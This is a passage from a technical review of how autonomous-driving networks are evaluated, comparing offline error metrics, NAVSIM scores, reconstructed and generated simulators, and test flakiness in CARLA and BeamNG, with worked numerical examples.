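The networks in that experiment had to handle a switch from real to simulated pictures. Codevilla's team avoided this problem in 2018 by training and testing 45 steering networks in CARLA. The networks differed in their amount of training data, number of layers and training method. Each predicted the steering angle from a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as turning left at the next junction. A program with perfect information about the town controlled the throttle and brakes.

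The team measured each network's offline error and success rate (the share of 25 trips it completed) at 11 stages of its training. The table gives the strength of the correlation between the two in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather. A value of 1 would mean that offline error predicts the success rate perfectly.

| Offline measure | Test images | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
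| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Front and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | Front camera | 0.64 |

The first row describes the usual offline test. A correlation of 0.39 means the error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). These figures exclude the half of the results with the worst offline scores, because the team wanted to compare reasonably good networks.

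Using test images from side cameras and from recordings with disturbed steering most improved the match between scores on recorded data and driving in simulation. The side cameras face 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned away from its lane. In the disturbed recordings, the steering was occasionally pushed and the program driving the car had to recover. Both kinds of recording test whether a network can correct a mistake.

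Changing the formula helped too. The squared error is dominated by a few large differences, while the absolute error gives them less weight. The thresholded relative error counts the share of images on which

$$|\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_i|\ge\alpha\,|\theta_i|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the correct steering angle, $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the network's angle and $\alpha$ is a fraction such as 0.1. On a bend that needs 10 degrees, a network can be almost 1 degree off without penalty. When the correct angle is 1 degree, it can be less than a tenth of a degree off.

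One of Codevilla's measures multiplied each signed error by the car's speed and added up the results over several steps, so that errors in opposite directions cancelled out and a steady bias grew. The team expected this to approximate how far the car would drift, but it correlated with driving success no better than the plain absolute error. A likely reason is that recorded images cannot show whether the network would have corrected the drift. The lack of improvement from accumulating errors is a difficulty for the explanation that Ul Haq and colleagues later gave.

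The team also tried using the measures to choose between networks, as an engineer would. They made 12 comparisons, each between two, three or four networks that differed in one respect. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in six comparisons, and the one with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in ten. Six is a poor result, since choosing at random would get almost five right on average. The result of ten is not very reliable, because each success rate comes from 25 trips. A single trip changes the rate by four percentage points, and in some comparisons the best driver won by one trip.

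In the familiar town, a network trained without any protection against overfitting had the highest squared error of the four networks, 0.0014, but completed 92% of its trips, while the network with the lowest error, 0.0007, completed 76%. In another case, two networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A wrong turn can take less than a second, so it barely affects an error averaged over hours of video.

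### Measuring the error just before the car fails

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) also criticized the use of averages in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, which replicated the earlier, two-network version of Ul Haq and colleagues' experiment. They objected that the experiment's offline error was averaged over the whole drive, including long stretches where nothing went wrong. Suppose a network is 1 degree off for 57 seconds and 10 degrees off for the last 3 seconds before it leaves the road. Its average error is 1.45 degrees, well below the limit of 2.5, even though it made an obvious mistake at the end. They also pointed out that the network and the simulator's own driver took different paths, so the offline images were not the ones the network saw as it failed.

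Stocco and colleagues used Donkey Car, the small physical car, and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its 11-metre track. They trained new networks with the designs of Autumn and Chauffeur on human-driven laps, and all of the networks could drive the track. The team then added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the camera images and collected 18 drives per network in which the car left the track.

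They measured the offline error in a new way:

1. They found the first image in which the car was off the track.
2. They took the 63 images before it, which cover three seconds.
3. For each of these, they searched the training data for the image that looked most similar, within the same part of the track.
4. They used the person's steering angle in that image as the correct answer.

In the simulator, the error exceeded 2.5 degrees before 16 of Autumn's 18 failures and all 18 of Chauffeur's. It stayed below that limit in all 36 drives without disturbances. When the team averaged the error over whole drives, as in the original experiment, the offline test detected only 7 of Autumn's failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. (These counts come from the paper's table, which does not match the percentages in its text.) Much of the original disagreement could therefore come from averaging.

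On the physical car, the offline test caught 16 of 18 failures for each network but also raised false alarms in 4 of 18 normal drives for Autumn and 5 of 18 for Chauffeur. (The paper's text, unlike its table, reports no missed failures for Chauffeur.) Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's false alarms and found that the network had driven in a different style from the person, without making a mistake. In one, the person was going too fast after a bend and had to correct the car's path on the straight, while the network steered straight ahead. In another, the network began a left turn a few images earlier than the person did.

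The team sees these results as support for offline testing. The results show that a network usually makes large errors shortly before a failure, so a slow build-up of tiny errors does not fully explain the failures. But they do not show that an offline test can replace a drive, because a laboratory can choose which three seconds to examine only after it has seen where the car left the track.

The comparison was also easy in one respect, because every failing drive had disturbed images and every safe drive had clean ones. A test that only recognised fog and blur would have scored perfectly. Ordinary development involves harder cases, such as a safe drive in fog or a failure in clear weather.

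### A larger error and a longer drive

Scores on recorded data and driving in simulation also gave opposite rankings for two small networks in *LaksNet* (Polamreddy and Zhang, 2023). The researchers trained a network with four convolutional layers to drive in the Udacity simulator. The network has 274,017 adjustable parameters, about half as many as their version of NVIDIA's steering network. They measured how long the car stayed on the track at an average of ten miles an hour.

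| Network | Time on the track | Mean squared error on 30 images |
|---|---|---|
| LaksNet | 150 seconds | 0.091 |
| NVIDIA's design | 120 seconds | 0.014 |

LaksNet's offline error was more than six times as large, but it drove 25% longer. Polamreddy and Zhang also tested nine well-known networks originally trained to classify photographs. Eight of them had a lower offline error than LaksNet, which ranked tenth of the eleven networks, but none stayed on the track for more than 50 seconds.

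The LaksNet paper suggests that LaksNet drove longer because it had not overfitted its training data. Another possible explanation is that the recorded steering angle is exactly zero on most of the 30 test images. People often steer a simulated car in short taps and let go in between, even on a bend. A network that turns smoothly through the bend then has an error on every image between the taps.

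Neither figure is very reliable. Thirty images make a very small test set, especially if they come from the same stretch of road. Polamreddy and Zhang report one time for each network and no repeated runs. The 30-second gap is about 134 metres at that speed, so one difficult bend may explain it. Both cars eventually left the track. The result illustrates how the two tests can conflict, but it is weak evidence that LaksNet drives better.

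### Planners that predict from the car's own motion

Newer end-to-end systems output a planned path instead of a single steering angle. On nuScenes, the usual offline test measures the distance between this path and the one the human driver took over the next three seconds. A second metric checks whether the planned path would have hit a recorded object.

In 2023, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* described a planner called AD-MLP that received no camera images. Its inputs were the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. Its paths matched the human driver's at least as closely as those of elaborate camera-based systems, although the camera-based systems did better on collisions. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, from the same year, pointed out that the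 cars in nuScenes drive straight ahead about three quarters of the time, and that camera-based planners which also receive the car's speed rely on it heavily.

A planner can score well on recorded data without knowing anything about the road. If a car is travelling straight at 10 metres a second and accelerates gently, at 0.3 metres per second squared, a planner that assumes a constant speed is off by 15 centimetres after one second, 60 centimetres after two and 1.35 metres after three, or 70 centimetres on average. If the planner also receives the acceleration, the error almost vanishes. It would go badly wrong if a child ran into the road, but such events are so rare in the recordings that they hardly affect the average.

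The car's recorded past motion also reflects what the human driver saw, which the planner should not be able to use. If the driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner can predict from the falling speed that the car is about to stop. In a closed loop, the past motion results from the planner's own decisions. A planner without cameras would never begin to brake for the light, and once it had stopped, it might never start again, because a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next few moments.

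Some researchers responded by removing the car's speed from the planner's inputs, which makes the offline comparison fairer but takes away information that a real car has. Others changed the test, and by 2026 researchers usually report closed-loop results for new end-to-end systems on sets of CARLA scenarios such as Bench2Drive, or scores from NAVSIM, which simulates a few seconds of the planned path through a recorded scene. Papers still report distance from the human's path on nuScenes, but on its own it is poor evidence of driving ability. UniAD, a camera-based planner that did very well on nuScenes in 2023, had the lowest Bench2Drive score of the seven learned systems that Gerstenecker and colleagues compared.

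### Whether an attack on a network changes the drive

Researchers usually evaluate attacks on driving networks by counting how many images fool a steering model or an object detector, but an attacker wants to make the car leave its lane or run a stop sign.

An attack by Chernikova and colleagues moved a steering prediction by two degrees, from 4.25 to 2.25. The following estimates assume that both angles refer to the front wheels and use the same car as before, travelling at 30 kilometres an hour with 2.8 metres between its axles. At 20 images a second, an attack on a single image changes the car's direction by about 0.3 degrees and puts it 12 centimetres off its path after 22.5 metres. If the attack succeeds on every image and the network never corrects the drift, the car is about 3.1 metres off its path after the same distance. The offline error on each attacked image is the same in both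 cases.

A detector in a modular system has further protection because the car doesn't react to single images. A tracking program links detections from one image to the next and keeps an object in memory when the detector misses it briefly, so an attack that hides a stop sign in most images won't necessarily make the car fail to stop. Suppose the tracker drops a sign only after 20 misses in a row. If misses were independent, an attack that hides the sign in 80% of images would cause 20 misses in a given stretch of 20 images only about 1% of the time, and an attack that hides it in 95% of images would do so 36% of the time. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring images look alike, so an attack may do better than this.

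*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested well-known attacks, which use patterns to hide stop signs from a detector, against a complete driving system. None made the car break a traffic rule. Earlier researchers had designed the patterns without considering how large a sign appears at each distance or when a car has to start braking. If a pattern hides the sign only when the car is a few metres away, the car is already stopping. A new attack that took both factors into account caused violations far more often, so the failure of the older attacks does not show that driving systems are safe from this kind of attack.

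Closed-loop tests in simulation can also exaggerate the effect of an attack. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) attacked steering networks on a physical Donkey Car and in its digital twin, and found the simulated car much easier to disrupt.

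## Simulators built from recorded drives

Several groups have built simulators from recorded drives, hoping to keep the real images and still let the network under test steer the car. Recorded video alone does not respond to the network's steering, while CARLA responds but shows streets drawn by artists.

If a network steers half a metre further left than the human driver did, the simulator needs an image of the street from the new position, but the recording has none. The cameras may not have captured everything visible from there. For example, a parked van may have hidden a pedestrian from them.

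Other traffic is just as difficult to simulate. The simplest method, log replay, makes every other road user repeat its recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Suppose a car followed the human driver at 50 kilometres an hour, 28 metres behind. If the network drives 10 kilometres an hour slower than the human did, the replayed car closes the gap in about ten seconds and runs into it. A real driver would have slowed down, so this crash is a false alarm. Replay can also hide a fault. If a recorded driver braked to let the human merge, the replayed car brakes at the same moment even if the network merges without checking for traffic.

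### Scoring a single four-second plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test that needs no new images. The network receives real camera images up to a chosen moment, then plans a path for the next four seconds. A program moves the car along that path on a map in steps of a tenth of a second, while all other road users move as they did in the recording. The car can stray any distance from the human driver's path because the network receives no further images, so none have to be rendered from the car's new position.

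The score for one scene is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area) is 0 if the car leaves the road and otherwise 1.
- EP (progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
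- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit someone by holding its speed and direction, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if the car accelerates and brakes smoothly.

Suppose a car is waiting behind a cyclist who has just set off, with a parked van on the other side of the street. The table shows scores for five plans, using invented values for progress.

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
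|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist at a distance | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Squeeze past and scrape the van | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Hit the cyclist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay put | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

Following the cyclist gets the highest score, as it should, but a car that never moves gets the same score as one that nearly hits somebody. The formula also has no term for stop signs or traffic lights, so a planner can run a red light at an empty junction without losing points.

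NAVSIM leaves out most of the kind of trivial scenes that made nuScenes easy. It excludes any scene in which a planner that just holds the car's speed and direction scored above 80%, which lowered that planner's average from 79% to 22%. A network that received the car's speed, acceleration and route but no images scored 65.6%, compared with 84.0% for TransFuser and 94.8% for the human drivers. Planners have since closed most of the gap to the human drivers, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6% for its planner, DrivoR.

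The developers ran 151 planners in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic on a map, to check the score against closed-loop driving. For every type of planner, the score tracked the closed-loop results better than a distance-based score did. However, nuPlan cannot produce camera images, so the planners received the true positions of everything around them. The comparison therefore does not show whether the score works equally well for networks that have to find the road in an image.

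In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight end-to-end systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The systems' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90. An older metric, distance from the human driver's path, had a correlation of −0.36 with driving score across seven systems (−1 would be ideal), which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Eight systems is a small sample, and the team acknowledges that a system's training data may differ between the two tests.

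The collision term alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it, so it barely distinguishes them. SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to over-cautious driving, for which Bench2Drive can deduct points. That explanation fits their data poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that overtook it in the Bench2Drive ranking, and the Bench2Drive scores in the comparison use a version of the rules without the deduction for slow driving.

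### Recorded frames seen from a new position

VISTA, a simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does produce new images, but only by rearranging old ones. It repeats four steps:

1. It works out where the network's last command has taken the car.
2. It finds the recorded frame taken closest to that position.
3. It estimates how far away each part of that frame is and places the pixels in three-dimensional space.
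4. It draws the view of those pixels from the car's new position.

Nearly everything in VISTA's images is real, apart from gaps and distortions where the simulated camera has moved from the recorded position. These grow with distance, and VISTA counts a crash once the car is more than two metres from the human driver's path. Other road users are part of the recorded frames, which the program chooses by position rather than time, so the whole street would freeze if the simulated car stopped. In this form, VISTA suits tests of lane keeping but not of driving in traffic.

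In *VISTA 2.0*, Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to laser scanners and event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. For each sensor, they trained one network only on recordings of human driving and another inside VISTA, where it could practise recovering from bad positions. With an ordinary camera by day, the network trained on recordings had a simulated crash rate of 8%, compared with 0.2% for the one trained in VISTA. As in Codevilla's experiments, the network with the smaller offline error crashed more.

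The team then drove both kinds of network on a physical Lexus on a test track, with three runs each and a total of 45 kilometres. The VISTA-trained networks again did much better, with both the camera and the laser scanner. They also recovered more often when the car started at an angle and two metres off centre. With the camera, the VISTA-trained network recovered in 90% of attempts, compared with 27% for the network trained on recordings. Amini and colleagues call the simulated and physical results consistent.

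The simulator results were mostly a reliable guide to the choice of training method. With event cameras, the VISTA-trained network needed far fewer interventions on the track than its rival, but it strayed further from the lane centre, although it had kept closer to the centre in five of six simulated conditions. The ranking of sensors also changed. Among the VISTA-trained networks, the one with the event camera crashed less than the one with the laser scanner in four of the six simulated conditions, but needed much more frequent interventions on the track. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because simulated crashes and physical interventions are different measures on different roads, but a laboratory that used the simulated crash rates to choose between these two sensors could well have chosen the worse one. These results come only from VISTA's developers.

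### Scenes rebuilt in three dimensions

VISTA draws each view from a single frame, while neural reconstruction combines all the frames of a drive into one model of the street. The usual method since 2023, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. A program draws the blobs from one of the recorded camera positions, compares the drawing with the photograph, and adjusts each blob's place, size, colour and transparency to reduce the difference. After many rounds over all the photographs, the program can draw the scene from positions where no camera has been. The model stores vehicles separately from the street, so a tester can move, remove or add them. UniSim (2023) used an earlier kind of neural reconstruction for closed-loop tests, and NeuroNCAP (2024) places another vehicle on a collision course with the tested car.

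NAVSIM's second version uses rebuilt scenes sparingly. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, keep the original test as a first stage, except that other vehicles now brake and follow according to a simple rule. Pedestrians still replay the recording. For the second stage, the team prepared images in advance from positions around the place that the human driver had reached after four seconds. These positions lie every half metre up to two metres to either side, and every five metres along the road. The network plans again from each position, and the positions nearest to where its own first plan ended count most:

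$$s=s_1\sum_i\hat{w}_i\,s_{2,i},\qquad \hat{w}_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $s_{2,i}$ the score from position $i$, $d_i$ the distance between that position and the end of the first plan, and $\sigma^2=0.1$. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two positions, 0.1 and 0.4 metres away, which get 68% and 32% of the weight. If the network scores 0.9 from the nearer one but 0 from the other because it drives off the road, the second-stage score is 0.61, which reduces a first-stage score of 0.83 to 0.51. The first version of NAVSIM would have reported 0.83, which doesn't reflect the network's failure to recover from a small error.

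The prepared views are sparse along the road, so a car that ends its first plan midway between two rows has none within 2.5 metres. The weights always add up to 1, so the nearest views still count in full despite that distance.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for one stage. It needed about 13 plans per scene instead of 80. These planners also worked from true positions rather than images, so the correlation supports the scoring method but does not test the rebuilt images. Cao and colleagues checked those images separately, using a camera-based network trained only on real ones. The middle column of the table shows how well the network's map of roads, walkways and vehicles overlaps with the true one.

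| Images | Overlap with the true map | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rebuilt, from the recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rebuilt, from the new positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rebuilding the image made the network noticeably worse at recognising its surroundings but hardly changed its average plan. Moving the car had the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues conclude that the network plans badly from unusual positions and that flaws in the images are not the main cause. This is plausible, but they had no real photographs from the new positions to confirm it. They explicitly claim no link between their scores and the results of physical vehicles.

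The second version is much harder than the first. DrivoR, which nearly matched human drivers on the original test, scored 54.5% on the new leaderboard as of March 2026. The best entry, a rule-based planner that received the true positions of all objects, scored 56.6%. The new test uses more difficult scenes and adds traffic lights and lane keeping to the score, so the rebuilt images are not the only cause of the lower scores.

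### Driving through a rebuilt street

Other simulators draw a new image after every step, as CARLA does. In HUGSIM, surrounding vehicles respond to the tested car, and the scenarios come in four levels of difficulty, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), NVIDIA's open simulator AlpaSim turns each recorded drive into a neural reconstruction for the camera images, a model of the ground surface and a map. It uses the ground model and the map to check whether the car has hit something or left the road.

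This separation keeps flaws in the image from affecting how the simulator judges a drive, but the network still relies on the image to steer. If a blurred patch hides a pedestrian, the network can hit someone it could not see, and the simulator records a collision.

AlpaSim can run a traffic model, but tests in it often use plain replay. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts openpilot to simulators of this kind, used replay in all its AlpaSim runs. NVIDIA's own results may show how replay affects scores. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the company's driving network Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 6.9% on 574 rebuilt scenes, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 of those percentage points. Following vehicles that never brake would produce this pattern. A newer network had a collision rate of 4.2%, and fewer rear collisions accounted for 2.3 points of the 2.7-point drop. The newer network may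 be safer, or it may only keep closer to the human driver's speed.

The images also limit where the car can be tested. For these tests, NVIDIA counts a collision or a departure from the road only while the car is within four metres of the human's path, so a car that swerves across two lanes before hitting something may have no incident recorded. Such a limit is necessary because NVIDIA found that the rebuilt video became much less like real video as the car moved away from the recorded path. Typical defects are blur, ghost images, missing areas and shapes floating in the air.

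### Video generated as the car drives

A generative world model, in this use, is a network that produces the camera video itself, one short piece at a time, in response to the car's movements. It has learned from thousands of hours of driving what streets look like, so it can draw a view that no camera recorded. NVIDIA's OmniDreams, which the company released with its code, learned from about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. To generate the next piece of video, it uses four inputs:

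- one real frame from the start of the scene;
- a written description of the weather, light and surroundings;
- a schematic drawing of the lanes, signs and road users as the car would see them, with a box for each vehicle or person;
- its memory of the frames it has already generated.

Only the first frame is a real image. The model generates every later frame to match a drawing of the lanes and of boxes marking other road users. The lanes and the road users' movements usually come from a recording. A tester can turn a sunny street into a snowy one by changing the description, or move a car by moving its box. Whether other drivers react depends mainly on the program that moves the boxes. If it replays a log, the traffic is as unresponsive as in any other replay.

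A car can travel further from the recorded path in generated video than in a rebuilt scene, and NVIDIA found that generated video remained much more stable that far from the path. But the video deteriorates over time. NVIDIA split 20-second videos into four equal parts and compared each with real video, using a distance measure on which lower is better. The distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Before NVIDIA changed the training to reduce this drift, the distance had risen to 409.2.

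Generating video also slows the car's reactions. With four cameras, OmniDreams produces 16 frames at a time, or 0.53 seconds of video, and the simulator has to set the car's path for that period in advance. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers more than seven metres before it can respond to anything new. A real vehicle that replans ten times a second might have braked in time.

NVIDIA ran other networks on the generated video to look for vehicles and lane markings, and the networks detected many of these in the right places. Its comparison of OmniDreams' training stages omits the networks' scores on the corresponding real clips, so readers cannot tell how much worse the networks perform on generated video.

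A tester can paint an animal into the first frame, and a specially trained version of OmniDreams then generates the animal's movement without needing a box. This is useful for testing the network on objects that were not in its training data. But a simulator that uses boxes to check for collisions has no position for the animal, so it cannot detect whether the car hits it.

Generated and rebuilt images can also be combined. Another version of OmniDreams repairs flawed images from a rebuilt scene, removing blur and gaps while keeping the street's measured layout. However, what it adds to fill a gap may look convincing but be wrong.

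Waymo introduced a world model in 2026. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, it adapts a general world model of the type Google calls Genie and generates camera and laser-scanner data from driving commands, a scene layout and written descriptions. NVIDIA also lists GAIA-2, a 2025 model from the British company Wayve that offers control over weather, other road users and the arrangement of cameras. Both descriptions are short summaries by a competitor, and neither compares results in the model with results on the road.

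### Realistic pictures and correct verdicts

NVIDIA calls OmniDreams a "faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing driving networks. Its evidence is a test of four networks on 501 scenes, run once with rebuilt images and once with generated ones, in which the networks ranked in the same order both times. NVIDIA reasons that rebuilt images are close to reality near the recorded path, so a simulator that gives the same results there must be close to reality too.

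Agreement on four networks is weak support for this. Three were the same network with four, two and one of its cameras switched on, and it would be expected to perform worse with fewer cameras. The fourth, which ranked first in both simulators, was built from OmniDreams. The four-metre rule also excluded situations far from the recorded path, which are the main reason for generating video. No physical car drove any of the scenes for this comparison, and NVIDIA developed both simulators and all the networks.

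Matching average scores can also conceal wrong results on individual scenes. Suppose a car fails on ten of 100 scenes on the road and on ten in the simulator, but only two of the scenes are the same. Eight of the simulated failures are then false alarms, and the simulator misses eight of the physical failures. The planning scores of 62.3 on recorded images and 61.0 on rebuilt ones could hide such differences. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that neither real-world content in a simulator nor a smaller visual gap is enough by itself to show that simulated and physical tests give the same results. Only 61 of the 235 studies they surveyed used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

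Testing the same scene on the road and in a simulator gives more direct evidence, and a simulator built from recordings makes such pairs easy to obtain. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use them to correct simulated results instead of trusting them. Let $F_i$ be a measurement from road drive $i$, such as the shortest time to collision, and $G_i$ the same measurement from its simulated copy. With $n$ such pairs and $k$ further scenes $G'_j$ that exist only in simulation, they estimate the average on the road as

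$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $\beta$ depends on how closely the two measurements are related. If the simulator always reports times that are half a second too long, the error appears in both sums with opposite signs and cancels out. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\rho^2\right)$$

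where $\rho$ is the correlation between road and simulator. With 100 pairs, 900 extra simulated scenes and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about 370 road drives. If the correlation is only 0.3, the 900 simulations are worth about nine extra drives.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, report that the method reduced the number of real tests needed in experiments on automated driving and on a four-legged robot. The method estimates average performance, and they stress that rare, extreme outcomes and known kinds of failure need separate tests.

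## Repeated runs and runs in a second simulator

A laboratory without a physical car can still check a simulated failure by repeating the test or running it in a different simulator. If the failure disappears, it may have been a chance result of one run or a defect in one simulator, or it may be a real fault that appears only some of the time.

### Why the same test can end differently

Software engineers call a test flaky if its verdict changes between runs with identical settings. Some simulators vary their runs on purpose, for example by choosing other drivers' behaviour at random. A tester can prevent this by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, but tests can still be flaky for several other reasons.

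Repeated runs can also differ because of the physics time step, the short interval by which a simulator advances its world. A game engine may set the length of each step by how long the computer took to draw the previous frame. Suppose a car brakes from 10 metres a second at 5 metres per second squared, and the simulator moves it at its current speed for a whole step before lowering the speed. The car stops after 10.25 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds, and after 10.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. The same test could therefore end in a near miss on one run and a collision on another, depending on how busy the computer was. Fixing the step length prevents this.

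Thread scheduling is harder to control. A simulator splits its work into threads that run at the same time, and the operating system controls their order. The order can affect even a simple sum, because computers round their results. Adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that the rounding is repeatable, so results differ only if the order changes. Rendering also shares processing time with the physics simulation, so an image may arrive late and show the driving network a position the car has already left. Many simulators offer a synchronous mode, in which each part waits for the others before the next step begins.

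Message delays can also make repeated runs of a complete driving program differ. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planning module always gives the same output for the same input. But the modules that detect and predict traffic run in parallel with it, and the planner uses the latest messages it has received. If a message about another car arrives just too late, the planner may use one that is a tenth of a second older. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres in that time.

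### How far simulated cars stray between runs

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA at a simulated T-junction. They wrote six scenarios with cars and pedestrians on fixed paths, ran each 1,000 times in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, and recorded each road user's position ten times a second. They also ran other programs alongside CARLA to load the computer's processors by up to 95%. The table shows the largest standard deviation in position they found for any road user at any moment.

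| Scenario | All data | Load of 75% or less, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian pass | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically none |
| Two pedestrians pass or collide | Practically none | Practically none |

These are standard deviations, so single runs could deviate by more than 59 centimetres. Most of the variation came after collisions. When a car hit a pedestrian, the path of a second, uninvolved car also began to vary about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues advise testers to end a run at the first collision. The variation also makes a count of later collisions in the same run unreliable.

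Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation on a loaded computer but did not remove it. The cars in the experiment followed fixed points, without a driving network. A network might correct a one-centimetre deviation, or it might respond to the slightly different picture with a different manoeuvre.

Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, there is about a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation in 100 runs.

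### How often the verdict changes

A deviation of a few centimetres matters to a tester only if it changes the test's verdict. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) checked for such changes in CARLA, using TransFuser++ with fixed settings. They split the standard CARLA benchmark routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each ten times. The results differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%).

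In one of the 40 scenarios, TransFuser++ encountered a red car at a four-way junction. Depending on the run, it drove through safely, hit the red car, blocked the junction, or blocked it and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. Results varied most in a scenario where a software bug let the car drive through a solid street barrier. The car did this in every run, but CARLA's sensor reported between zero and five collisions.

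Osikowicz and colleagues define flakiness broadly. They counted eight kinds of offence and called a scenario potentially flaky if any count changed between runs, so a scenario with one collision in one run and two in the next is flaky even though the car fails both times. Using many counts also raises the share of scenarios called flaky. If each count varied in 4% of scenarios, independently of the others, 28% of scenarios would be flaky.

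A newer version of CARLA did not solve the problem. In a follow-up study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the 220 Bench2Drive routes ten times each and found 96 (43.6%) of them flaky. Counts of driving much slower than the surrounding traffic varied most. That is hardly a safety failure, but counts of collisions with other vehicles varied second most. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, or about a tenth of a second. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that most of the variation begins while CARLA sets up the scenario, so fixing the setup might make many tests repeatable.

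They also report that the similarity of two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Small differences can produce a figure this low, because the measure multiplies the similarity of every sensor reading and every command, and 12 seconds contain 480 of these. If each were 99.5% alike in the two runs, the product would be 9%.

Flakiness on this scale affects single verdicts much more than averages. If all 96 flaky routes were coin tosses between success and failure, a system's success rate on Bench2Drive would vary by about 2.2 percentage points (one standard deviation) from run to run. A gap of one or two points between two systems that each ran once may therefore be due to chance.

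MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was far more consistent. In the 2025 study, none of its 200 scenarios was flaky, and in the follow-up, three of 1,000 were. But its scenarios have no pedestrians or cyclists, and the driver was a small network that used distance readings instead of camera images, so the comparison does not isolate the simulator's effect.

### Why other studies found 1% or 74%

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) compared five combinations of simulator and driver. (This is not the Amini who worked on VISTA.) They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination, or 100 for TransFuser because it was slow, and ran every test ten times. The table shows the share of tests they list as changing between pass and fail.

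| Simulator and driver | Keeping to the lane | Distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular, with neural networks) | 1% | 6% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 67% | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1% | Not tested |

Some of these rates are doubtful because they do not fit the results of another experiment in the same paper. The 74% represents 744 tests, which is also the number of BeamNG tests that failed at least once in ten runs. If all of these tests had also passed at least once, a single run of all 1,000 tests should have produced about 670 failures at most, but it produced 712. The 74% may therefore include tests that failed every time. The 67% for lane keeping does not have this problem.

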